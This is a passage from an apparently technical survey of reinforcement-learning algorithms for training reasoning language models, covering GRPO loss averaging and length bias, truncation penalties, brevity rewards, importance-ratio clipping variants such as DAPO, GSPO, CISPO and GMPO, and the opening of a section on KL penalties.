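The loss for a single group can combine tens of thousands of token-level terms. The averaging method determines how much a long answer counts compared with a short one, so it can make answers grow or shrink during training even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

### Three ways to average

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the clipped term for token $t$ of answer $i$. The original GRPO averages within each answer and then over the $G$ answers. DAPO averages over all tokens at once. Dr. GRPO divides every answer's sum by the same constant $L$, such as the maximum answer length:

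$$\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_i\frac{1}{\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_t\ell_{i,t}}_{\text{per answer}}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sum_i\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_i\sum_t\ell_{i,t}}_{\text{over all tokens}}\qquad\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_i\frac1L\sum_t\ell_{i,t}}_{\text{by a constant}}$$

Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 500 tokens, three wrong answers of 500 tokens and three wrong answers of 5,000. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.732 and each wrong one −0.577. With per-answer averaging, each token of a 500-token wrong answer gets a weight of −0.577/500 = −0.00115, and each token of a 5,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of that. The table compares the three rules, using $L=8{,}000$ and multiplying all weights by the group size:

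| Averaging | Token in a 500-token wrong answer | Token in a 5,000-token wrong answer | All correct answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | −0.00115 | −0.000115 | +3.46 | −3.46 |
| Over all tokens | −0.00026 | −0.00026 | +0.79 | −4.35 |
| By a constant | −0.00007 | −0.00007 | +0.22 | −1.19 |

The last two rules differ only by a constant factor within one group, but they can differ more across groups. DAPO's formula divides by the number of tokens in the group, so a token counts for less when the answers to its question are long. The code in Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of an online course, divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which removes that difference between questions.

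Dividing by a constant stays closest to the policy gradient. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the exact gradient weights every token's term by the full advantage, however long the answer is. A constant divisor only rescales the update, as a lower learning rate would.

### Why per-answer averaging favors long wrong answers

Suppose a model's wrong answers to a problem are sometimes 500 tokens long and sometimes 5,000. Per-answer averaging pushes down each token of the short answer ten times as much as each token of the long one, including the token that ends the answer. Over many updates, a larger share of the model's wrong answers are long. Correct answers shift towards shorter ones, because each token of a short correct answer gets a larger push upwards.

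The net effect therefore depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy makes answers shorter and low accuracy makes them longer. It describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where the positive and negative contributions roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to find objects in crowded images, reports that shorter answers were more likely to have positive advantages early in training, so per-answer averaging pushed the model to list fewer objects. Dividing by a constant instead, as Dr. GRPO does, removes that pressure.

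The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that developers carried this habit over from pretraining, where text fills a context of fixed length and the divisor is therefore constant. Dividing by length may also be why answers grow longer in a PPO run.

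### Longer answers and better reasoning

Many readers took the growing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues tested this by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, reward and length rose together under both. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow the same way. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

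A similar pattern appeared in a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining. With GRPO, both accuracy and length increased, which could be mistaken for the model learning to reason at length. With Dr. GRPO, accuracy still improved but length grew much less. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which may have contributed to the difference, but the extra length appeared mainly in wrong answers, as expected from the length bias.

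Longer answers are thus poor evidence of improved ability unless accuracy also rises, and even then the loss may cause part of the growth. The bias in the loss does not explain all of it, however, since some growth remained under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Words like "wait" are also poor evidence of improved ability. Liu and colleagues found such self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning, and in R1-Zero's answers it did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

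*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and attributes longer answers mainly to the combination of length scaling and equal credit for every token. Dr. GRPO removes the scaling but keeps the equal credit, and that was enough to stop the runaway growth in Liu and colleagues' runs. Equal credit alone therefore seems an unlikely explanation.

### What token averaging costs

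In ByteDance's GRPO runs, very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. Per-answer averaging penalized each of those tokens too weakly to discourage them, and length and entropy then rose in an unhealthy way. *DAPO* therefore averages over tokens, which penalizes a bad pattern as strongly in a long answer as in a short one. The change added little to the final score, but *DAPO* credits it with steadier training.

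However, long answers dominate the update. In the example above, the three 5,000-token answers supply 86% of the tokens. Since they are all wrong, the total push away from wrong answers is 5.5 times the push towards correct ones. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this a systematic negative bias and removes it by normalizing advantages over tokens instead of answers, so that the advantages sum to zero over all tokens.

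Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, express the imbalance as a formula. For a group with $k$ correct answers and $N$ tokens in total, token averaging gives an objective proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right),$$

where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are their average token terms without the advantage. With per-answer averaging, the two lengths disappear from the formula. Their own method averages over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong answers, then weights the two averages by $k/G$ and $(G-k)/G$. The two sides balance again, and long answers still count for more than short ones on the same side.

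Before the first update on a batch, every importance ratio is 1 and each token's term equals its advantage, so under token averaging the loss is above zero whenever wrong answers are longer on average. In the example, it would be 0.45. Huang and colleagues present a loss that drifts far above zero as evidence that token averaging is harmful, but the exact policy gradient has the same imbalance and is not biased by it, because the baseline's contribution averages out over many samples. The more likely problem is noise, since a few very long answers contribute most of each update.

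Their accuracy results are more informative. They changed only the averaging rule within DAPO and trained each model for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks at its peak and at the last step:

| Model and training set | Per answer | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
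| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Token averaging reached a higher peak than per-answer averaging on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but per-answer averaging ended higher on Qwen3-1.7B. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to answer length. The Qwen2.5 model's answers varied more in length, which makes weighting answers equally more harmful, while Qwen3 had a larger length gap between correct and wrong answers. The balanced rule had the best final score in three of the four settings, though most differences were small.

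*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier comparison on Qwen3-8B. Token averaging worked better on the base model, while per-answer averaging usually worked better on the post-trained version. Huang and colleagues' models differed in the same way, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a base model and Qwen3-1.7B had already been post-trained. Token averaging or a constant divisor is therefore a reasonable default for base models, but the evidence does not support using either for every model.

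### Answers cut off by the token limit

Every training run limits the length of an answer. If the model reaches the limit before giving its result, the verifier finds no answer and marks the attempt wrong, even if the reasoning so far was sound. The update then makes that reasoning less likely. *DAPO* treats this penalty as noise in the reward.

One remedy is overlong filtering, which removes the tokens of truncated answers from the loss so that they are neither rewarded nor penalized. ByteDance found that this made training much more stable and improved accuracy. In *Part I*, filtering clearly helped with a length limit of 8,000 tokens but made little difference with 20,000. At the higher limit, most truncated answers were repetitive or failed to end, so the filter mainly exempted answers that deserved a penalty. At the lower limit, it spared more reasoning that was useful but unfinished.

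DAPO also adds a soft penalty, which grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & \lvert y\rvert\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt]\dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-\lvert y\rvert}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<\lvert y\rvert\le L_{\max}\\[6pt]-1, & \lvert y\rvert>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

ByteDance set the limit $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and the buffer $L_{\text{cache}}$ to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens gets a penalty of (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096 = −0.5. DAPO gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the total reward is +0.5 if this answer is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. A correct answer inside the buffer therefore scores higher than any wrong answer.

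Another option is to raise the length limit in stages. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of 8,192, 16,384 and 24,576 tokens, following an earlier project which found that most overlong answers were wrong or endlessly repetitive. The low initial limit avoids generating many useless tokens early on, and the later increases leave room for longer reasoning.

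### When rewards for brevity backfire

DAPO's penalty affects only answers near the limit. Other recipes reward every token saved, and this can make length and accuracy fall together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied this in 11 configurations of GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with groups of 16, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Apart from a fixed reward for format, the main experiment used

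$$r=c+0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)-\beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is 8,192. With $\beta=0$, only correct answers have a reward that depends on length. The untrained model scored 88.8% on 500 MATH problems with an average of 5,553 tokens. Accuracy and average length then developed as follows:

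| Run | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| $\beta=0$, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| $\beta=0.10$ | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that length signals on wrong answers cause a structural collapse, and that restricting these signals to correct answers is necessary but not sufficient. They attribute the collapse to two effects. In mixed groups, the length penalty steadily favors shorter wrong answers. In groups where every answer is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in length, as it does with any small secondary reward.

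The second effect is real, but Lee and colleagues are wrong to suggest that the advantages grow without limit. In a group of 16, none can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. The same magnification happens when every answer is correct, which may explain why the second run with $\beta=0$ collapsed.

The case against penalizing wrong answers is weaker. As printed, the formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, so it should make wrong answers longer, not shorter. One of the two runs without this term also collapsed, as did GRPO-LEAD, a published method that gives every wrong answer a flat −1 and rewards brevity only in correct ones. GRPO-LEAD ended at 55.8% with 1,005 tokens. A better-supported explanation is that constant pressure for brevity is dangerous whichever answers it applies to.

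Their fix, ACOER, adjusts that pressure during training. Only correct answers earn a bonus for brevity, measured against a budget of 85% of the recent average length of correct answers or 512 tokens, whichever is larger. The bonus's weight starts at 0.02, grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two points or more over 100 steps. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. On the hardest MATH problems, however, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The result comes from one training run on one small model, and one of the two simpler $\beta=0$ runs also stayed fairly stable, so it is not yet strong evidence that ACOER prevents collapse.

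Stopping training early may achieve much of the same reduction in length. At step 400, the run with $\beta=0.01$ had already cut length by 48% and lost only one point of accuracy. Mu and colleagues rewarded brevity only for correct answers to problems the model usually solved, then chose the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than one point on a validation set. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, average length fell by 25.8% with accuracy close to its original level. The limit alone reduced length by only 5.6%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the same reward lowered average accuracy from 62.8% to 60.8%.

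## Limiting each update: importance ratios and clipping

GRPO needs to limit how far one batch of answers can move the model, because the answers become less reliable for computing updates as the model moves away from the policy that generated them. Like PPO, it does this by clipping each token's importance ratio. Later variants differ mainly in how they treat tokens whose ratios have passed the limit.

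### Several updates from one batch

Adding GPUs lets developers generate more answers in the same time, but it doesn't make the longest answer in a batch finish sooner. They therefore generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and make one update from each. In *DAPO*, ByteDance generated 16 answers to each of 512 questions and split the 8,192 answers into 16 mini-batches.

On the first of the 16 updates, the model is still the one that generated the answers. Each token's current and old probabilities are equal, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient of $\rho A$ is $\rho A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which at $\rho=1$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The ratio may not be exactly 1 in implementations that take the old probability from separate sampling software, which computes it slightly differently.

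From the second update onwards, the ratios drift away from 1. Each answer enters only one mini-batch, so its ratios change because of updates made on other answers. If several correct answers contain the same phrase, the early mini-batches raise the phrase's probability, and by the tenth mini-batch its ratio may be above 1.2. Clipping then drops those tokens from the update. However, it does not stop a token from crossing the limit, because a token with a ratio of 1.19 still contributes its full gradient, and the resulting update can raise its ratio well above 1.2.

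Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) tested how much clipping matters at different numbers of updates per batch in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics, always using 1,024 answers per update. With one update per batch, when clipping has no effect, the most stable method was the basic policy gradient with a correction for the sampling software. With two or four updates per batch, runs without clipping collapsed early. Stable runs reached about the same peak accuracy regardless of the number of updates per batch. Splitting a batch into several updates therefore makes training faster but not more accurate, and clipping is part of what keeps it stable.

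### The clipped objective, case by case

GRPO uses the smaller of the unclipped term $\rho A$ and the clipped term. The two differ only when the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2, and the sign of the advantage then determines which is smaller. The following table uses a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The last column gives the coefficient of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$.

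| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Weight of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Clipped | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Unclipped | +0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | Clipped | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | Unclipped | −1.5 |

Clipping removes the gradient only when a token has moved far in the direction its advantage favors, so it does not bound the last row of the table. If a token in a wrong answer had probability 0.001 at sampling and has 0.05 now, its ratio is 50, and its gradient gets 50 times the weight it would have had on the first update. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that GRPO is more exposed to this than PPO because GRPO also penalizes the useful tokens in a wrong answer, which PPO with a good critic seldom does.

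Dual clipping adds a floor for negative advantages. With a constant $c$ greater than 1, the term becomes

$$\max\Big\{\min\big[\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big],\ cA\Big\}\qquad\text{if } A<0.$$

The idea comes from *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which trained agents on games played by many different versions of the policy, so very large ratios could occur. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses it for the same reason to train agents that operate websites. With $c=3$, the floor holds the term at −3 for any ratio above 3, so the gradient is zero. This stops the token that rose from 0.001 to 0.05 in a wrong answer from disturbing the update, but it also means the update doesn't push that token's probability back down.

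### Clip-higher

A symmetric range limits probability increases more tightly for rare tokens than for common ones, as *DAPO* shows with two tokens from a correct answer. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that had probability 0.01 at sampling loses its gradient once it reaches 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The upper limit cannot affect any token that started above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. In ByteDance's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

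ByteDance therefore raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8, a change it calls clip-higher. The rare token's probability can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds because the old policy is replaced at each new batch. A token that rose exactly to its limit in every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches with a limit of 1.2, and in 16 with a limit of 1.28.

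The lower limit also protects variety, by restricting how far each batch can reduce the probabilities of tokens in wrong answers. *DAPO* warns that with a wider range below 1, these probabilities could fall to zero, leaving the model with fewer kinds of answer to sample. Adding clip-higher raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38 and slowed the fall in entropy. Clip-higher alone does not make training stable, as the collapse in Hou and colleagues' asynchronous experiments showed.

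The best upper limit is also hard to guess. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to long training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model to estimate the pass rate each run would approach with unlimited compute. As they raised DAPO's upper limit, this estimated pass rate first rose and then fell, and they settled on a limit of 1.26. This makes the upper limit more important than most settings they studied, which mainly changed how quickly a run approached its final pass rate.

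Some researchers think the ratio is the wrong measure. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.013, its ratio is 1.3, which is outside the clipping range, although the probability has changed by only 0.003. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change, 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the range. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ratio test with an estimate of how much the old and new policies' distributions differ, and reports more stable and efficient training than with GRPO. *BandPO* (2026) keeps the ratio but computes a different range for each token from its probability. Both methods address the cause of a problem that clip-higher only eases, but clip-higher is still far more widely used.

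### What clipping does at a value of 10

DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a lower value can cut off the gradients of many tokens and make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable.

If the ratio is computed per token, as in most implementations, the range runs from −9 to 11. A ratio is never negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and clipping never drops a token from a wrong answer. The upper limit affects only tokens from correct answers that have become more than 11 times as likely within 16 updates. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this can happen only to tokens that started with a probability below 1/11, or about 0.09.

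The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* divides the probability of the whole answer under the current policy by its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of all the token ratios. With the clip parameter set to 10, the upper limit is 11. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the ratio reaches that limit when the tokens become 0.024% more likely on average, so a limit that hardly matters for tokens could be quite strict for answers. Later researchers have read the paper as clipping either token ratios or whole-answer ratios, and the setting of 10 can't be used to choose a value for other runs unless one knows which ratio DeepSeek's code used. On either reading, the clip does not limit how far training can reduce the probability of wrong answers.

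Both problems DeepSeek warned about appeared in an experiment that used data from much older versions of the model. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates per batch. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping dropped more and more tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

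Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to wrong answers in which some token had become extremely unlikely, with a ratio below about 0.0001. Removing only those tokens from the loss did not help, but removing the tokens that came after them did. This is because the current model would almost never write the text leading up to the later tokens, yet GRPO weights each one by its own ratio, which may be close to 1. They therefore keep the wide range but drop any wrong answer that contains an extremely unlikely token. Across five models, this matched or beat standard GRPO on four and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average, because the system switched between sampling and training only four times.

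### GSPO: one ratio per answer

The experiment points to a gap in GRPO's correction, which never computes the exact importance ratio for an answer, the ratio of whole-answer probabilities. This ratio is difficult to use because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. No single clipping range could therefore suit answers of different lengths.

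Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, solve this by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/\lvert o_i\rvert}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_{t}\log\rho_{i,t}\right).$$

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratio in the clipped objective with $s_i$, the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios. If an answer has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, $s_i$ is 1.01. Because all tokens in an answer share this ratio, clipping keeps or drops whole answers. The paper argues that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, and the verifier rewards whole answers. It also argues that GRPO computes each token's weight from one sample, which adds noise instead of correcting for the mismatch between the old and new policies.

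The objection about single samples is weak because training averages over many tokens and answers. For any given preceding text, the token ratio corrects the next-token distribution, but GRPO leaves out the change in how likely the model is to reach that text, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. GSPO doesn't fully restore this either, because it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of the exact ratio for the whole answer. At GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004, a 1,000-token answer has become about 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token answer about 55 times as likely.

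The Qwen team compared GSPO and GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with four updates per batch. The clipping range was 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and a tuned 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. With the same compute, GSPO reached a higher training reward and did better on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. Unlike GSPO, GRPO also needed a technique that keeps the choice of experts for each token fixed.

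GSPO clipped a share of tokens about 100 times as large as GRPO did, yet it learned faster. Zheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients must be noisy. A simpler explanation fits the same numbers. Any answer that GSPO keeps because its weight is within the clipping range has a weight within 0.04% of 1, so the weights barely change the gradient. GSPO is then almost the same as the plain policy gradient with the answers whose probabilities changed most left out. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on the same kind of model by removing the weights and keeping the clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

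*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* notes two problems with dropping whole answers. An answer outside the range loses all its tokens, including those that have hardly changed, and large local changes can average out in an answer that stays inside. The second problem gets worse with length. If one token in a 20,000-token answer became 100 times as likely and the others stayed the same, $s_i$ would be only 1.00023. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. This criticism is less convincing, because a token's ratio shows how much its probability has changed, not whether it helped solve the problem.

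The most telling reply came from the Qwen team itself. Five months after GSPO, Zheng, Lin and colleagues defended the token-level objective. Write each token ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If the $\delta_t$ are small,

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side is the gradient of the token-level objective, before any averaging over length. GRPO-style updates are therefore a reasonable approximation as long as the model stays close to the policy that sampled the answers. With 1,000 tokens at 1.0001, the approximation gives 1.100 and the exact product is 1.105. At 1.01 it gives 11 instead of 21,000. This makes clipping part of the justification for token-level training, since it helps keep the ratios in the region where the approximation holds. In their experiments, they clipped single tokens and found that this worked well enough to leave whole-answer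 clipping for later study.

### CISPO: bounding the weight and keeping the token

The Chinese company MiniMax came to the opposite conclusion about dropping data. While training M1, a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, it found that GRPO failed to encourage long reasoning and traced this to clipping. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. Their importance ratios rose steeply after the first update on a batch, so clipping could exclude them from the other 15 updates. MiniMax tried clip-higher, but it helped too little.

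Its own algorithm, CISPO, clips the weight and leaves the gradient in place:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\rho_{\max})\big]\,\hat A_{i,t}\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right].$$

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means that the optimizer treats the bracket as a fixed number. In GRPO, the gradient comes from the ratio, so clipping the ratio removes the gradient. CISPO gets its gradient from the logarithm instead, so the gradient remains when the weight reaches its cap. The full definition also allows a lower limit on the weight, but MiniMax did not use one for M1, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the lower limit as zero.

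The next table compares the gradient weights of four tokens, again with advantages of +1 and −1. The dual-clipping weights use $c=3$, and the CISPO weights use a cap of 5.

| Token | GRPO | GRPO with dual clipping | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, ratio 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Correct answer, ratio 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong answer, ratio 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer, ratio 50 | −50 | 0 | −5 |

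In the last row, CISPO has an advantage over dual clipping because it limits the token's influence while still pushing its probability down. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes capping the weights as a trade-off that adds some bias and reduces variance. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's mathematics data, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps.

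Critics worry about the third row, where CISPO keeps pushing down tokens that have already become much less likely. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that CISPO often oscillated, and attributes this to a penalty that stays at a fixed strength however far the token has fallen. The penalty is fixed only in versions with a lower limit on the weight. Without that limit, the weight shrinks with the ratio, to −0.1 at a ratio of 0.1.

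Zheng, Lin and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss because their runs without clipping capped the weights at 5, which made them very similar to CISPO, and those runs collapsed. However, as a stress test, they sampled answers at lower numerical precision than they used for training. MiniMax had used CISPO for its large models, and Khatri and colleagues ran it on a mixture-of-experts model without instability after raising the precision of the model's last layer. CISPO therefore seems to need accurate probabilities more than clipped training does, though no experiment has confirmed this by varying precision and clipping together.

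### Geometric-mean policy optimization

*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines features of GRPO and GSPO. GMPO multiplies the advantage by the geometric mean of the token ratios, as GSPO does, but clips each token's ratio before taking the mean. A clipped token contributes no gradient, but the other tokens in the answer still do. Large ratios in wrong answers remain unclipped, as in GRPO, but averaging over all the tokens makes them much less harmful.

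This lets GMPO use a wider clipping range, from $e^{-0.4}$ to $e^{0.4}$, or about 0.67 to 1.49, but the most extreme ratios during training still stayed closer to 1 than in GRPO with a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping whole answers instead of tokens, or not clipping at all, produced more extreme ratios.

| Starting model and test | GRPO | GMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five mathematics benchmarks | 42.5 | 43.9 |
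| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, same benchmarks | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, same benchmarks | 59.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, geometry with images | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, household tasks in a text simulation | 72.8 | 85.9 |

The gains are consistent in direction, but a few questions could account for the smaller ones. The mathematics averages include AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GMPO scored 3.3 points lower than GRPO on AIME. GMPO also differs from GRPO in both the kind of mean and the clipping range, and a wider range might have helped GRPO too.

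### Which differences survive equal tuning

Most comparisons published in 2026 appear in papers that propose a new method and use these algorithms as baselines. In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026), GSPO had the best average of five baselines, 0.454 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of RLOO, PPO, GRPO and DAPO. *CLIPO* (2026) compares GRPO, GSPO, DAPO and GMPO with the same data, batch size and learning rate. This is fairer than comparing scores from separate papers, but it gives GSPO the narrow clipping range its developers recommend. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise takes each method's clipping limits from the original implementation. It also filters out silent groups only for DAPO, so DAPO's score there reflects this filtering as well as its clipping.

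Clipping limits published for one model may not suit another. Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO's original limits, a few ten-thousandths from 1, did not work well on their model, but limits about ten times as far from 1 did. Results obtained with the original limits may therefore reflect a poorly tuned GSPO. The same applies to DAPO, whose performance ceiling depended on the exact upper limit.

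Khatri and colleagues' October 2025 study comes closest to an equally tuned comparison, since it tried several clipping limits for each of DAPO, GSPO and CISPO. In their initial setup, GSPO and CISPO both had much higher performance ceilings than DAPO, and CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training. They then combined their best choices, including CISPO and higher precision in the model's last layer, into one recipe and changed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In this recipe, replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss changed the ceiling by no more than 0.02, about the difference between repeated runs. The large gap in the initial setup therefore depended on other parts of that setup. Numerical precision probably explains some of it, since they report that the precision fix greatly improved results with GRPO- and DAPO-style losses.

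CISPO kept a small lead in speed. In the fitted curves, the share of the total gain that a run has achieved after compute $C$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which it has made half its gain. $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If both had the same $C_{mid}$, a run with four times that compute would have made 94% of its gain with CISPO and 92% with DAPO.

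The methods differ more clearly in how much tuning they need. CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8, and GSPO was insensitive to small changes in its limits once they had the right order of magnitude. DAPO needed a careful search to match them. For a team that can afford only one long run, CISPO's low sensitivity to its cap is a better reason to choose it than its benchmark scores.

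Whether GSPO is more stable remains disputed. The Qwen team reported steady training, but Khatri and colleagues had several GSPO runs suddenly lose performance partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for their 8-billion-parameter model but repeatedly failed for Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. They looked for a bug in their implementation and found none.

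## Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far the policy moves from the one that sampled the current batch, and a KL penalty to limit how far it moves from a reference model, which may stay the same for the whole run. Because clipping uses a new comparison policy for each batch, the small changes it allows can add up over many batches, and only the KL penalty limits their total.

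Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. Clipping doesn't involve the reference policy, but *DeepTool* (2026), a GRPO recipe for models that call tools while they reason, describes it as a safeguard against deviating too far from that policy. The recipe sets the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0, and clipping has no effect in the simplified objective it gives for one update per batch, so nothing in that objective limits drift over the run.

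### Why RLHF needed the penalty

The KL penalty comes from training with learned reward models. Its usual purpose there is to limit reward hacking, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, so developers kept the policy close to the model that wrote such answers.

If training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best possible policy is

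$$\pi^*(o\mid q)\propto\pi_{ref}(o\mid q)\,e^{\,r(q,o)/\beta}.$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty limits training to multiplying the odds of a correct answer by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Answers that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so the penalty also preserves some variety among correct answers.

### The case for dropping it

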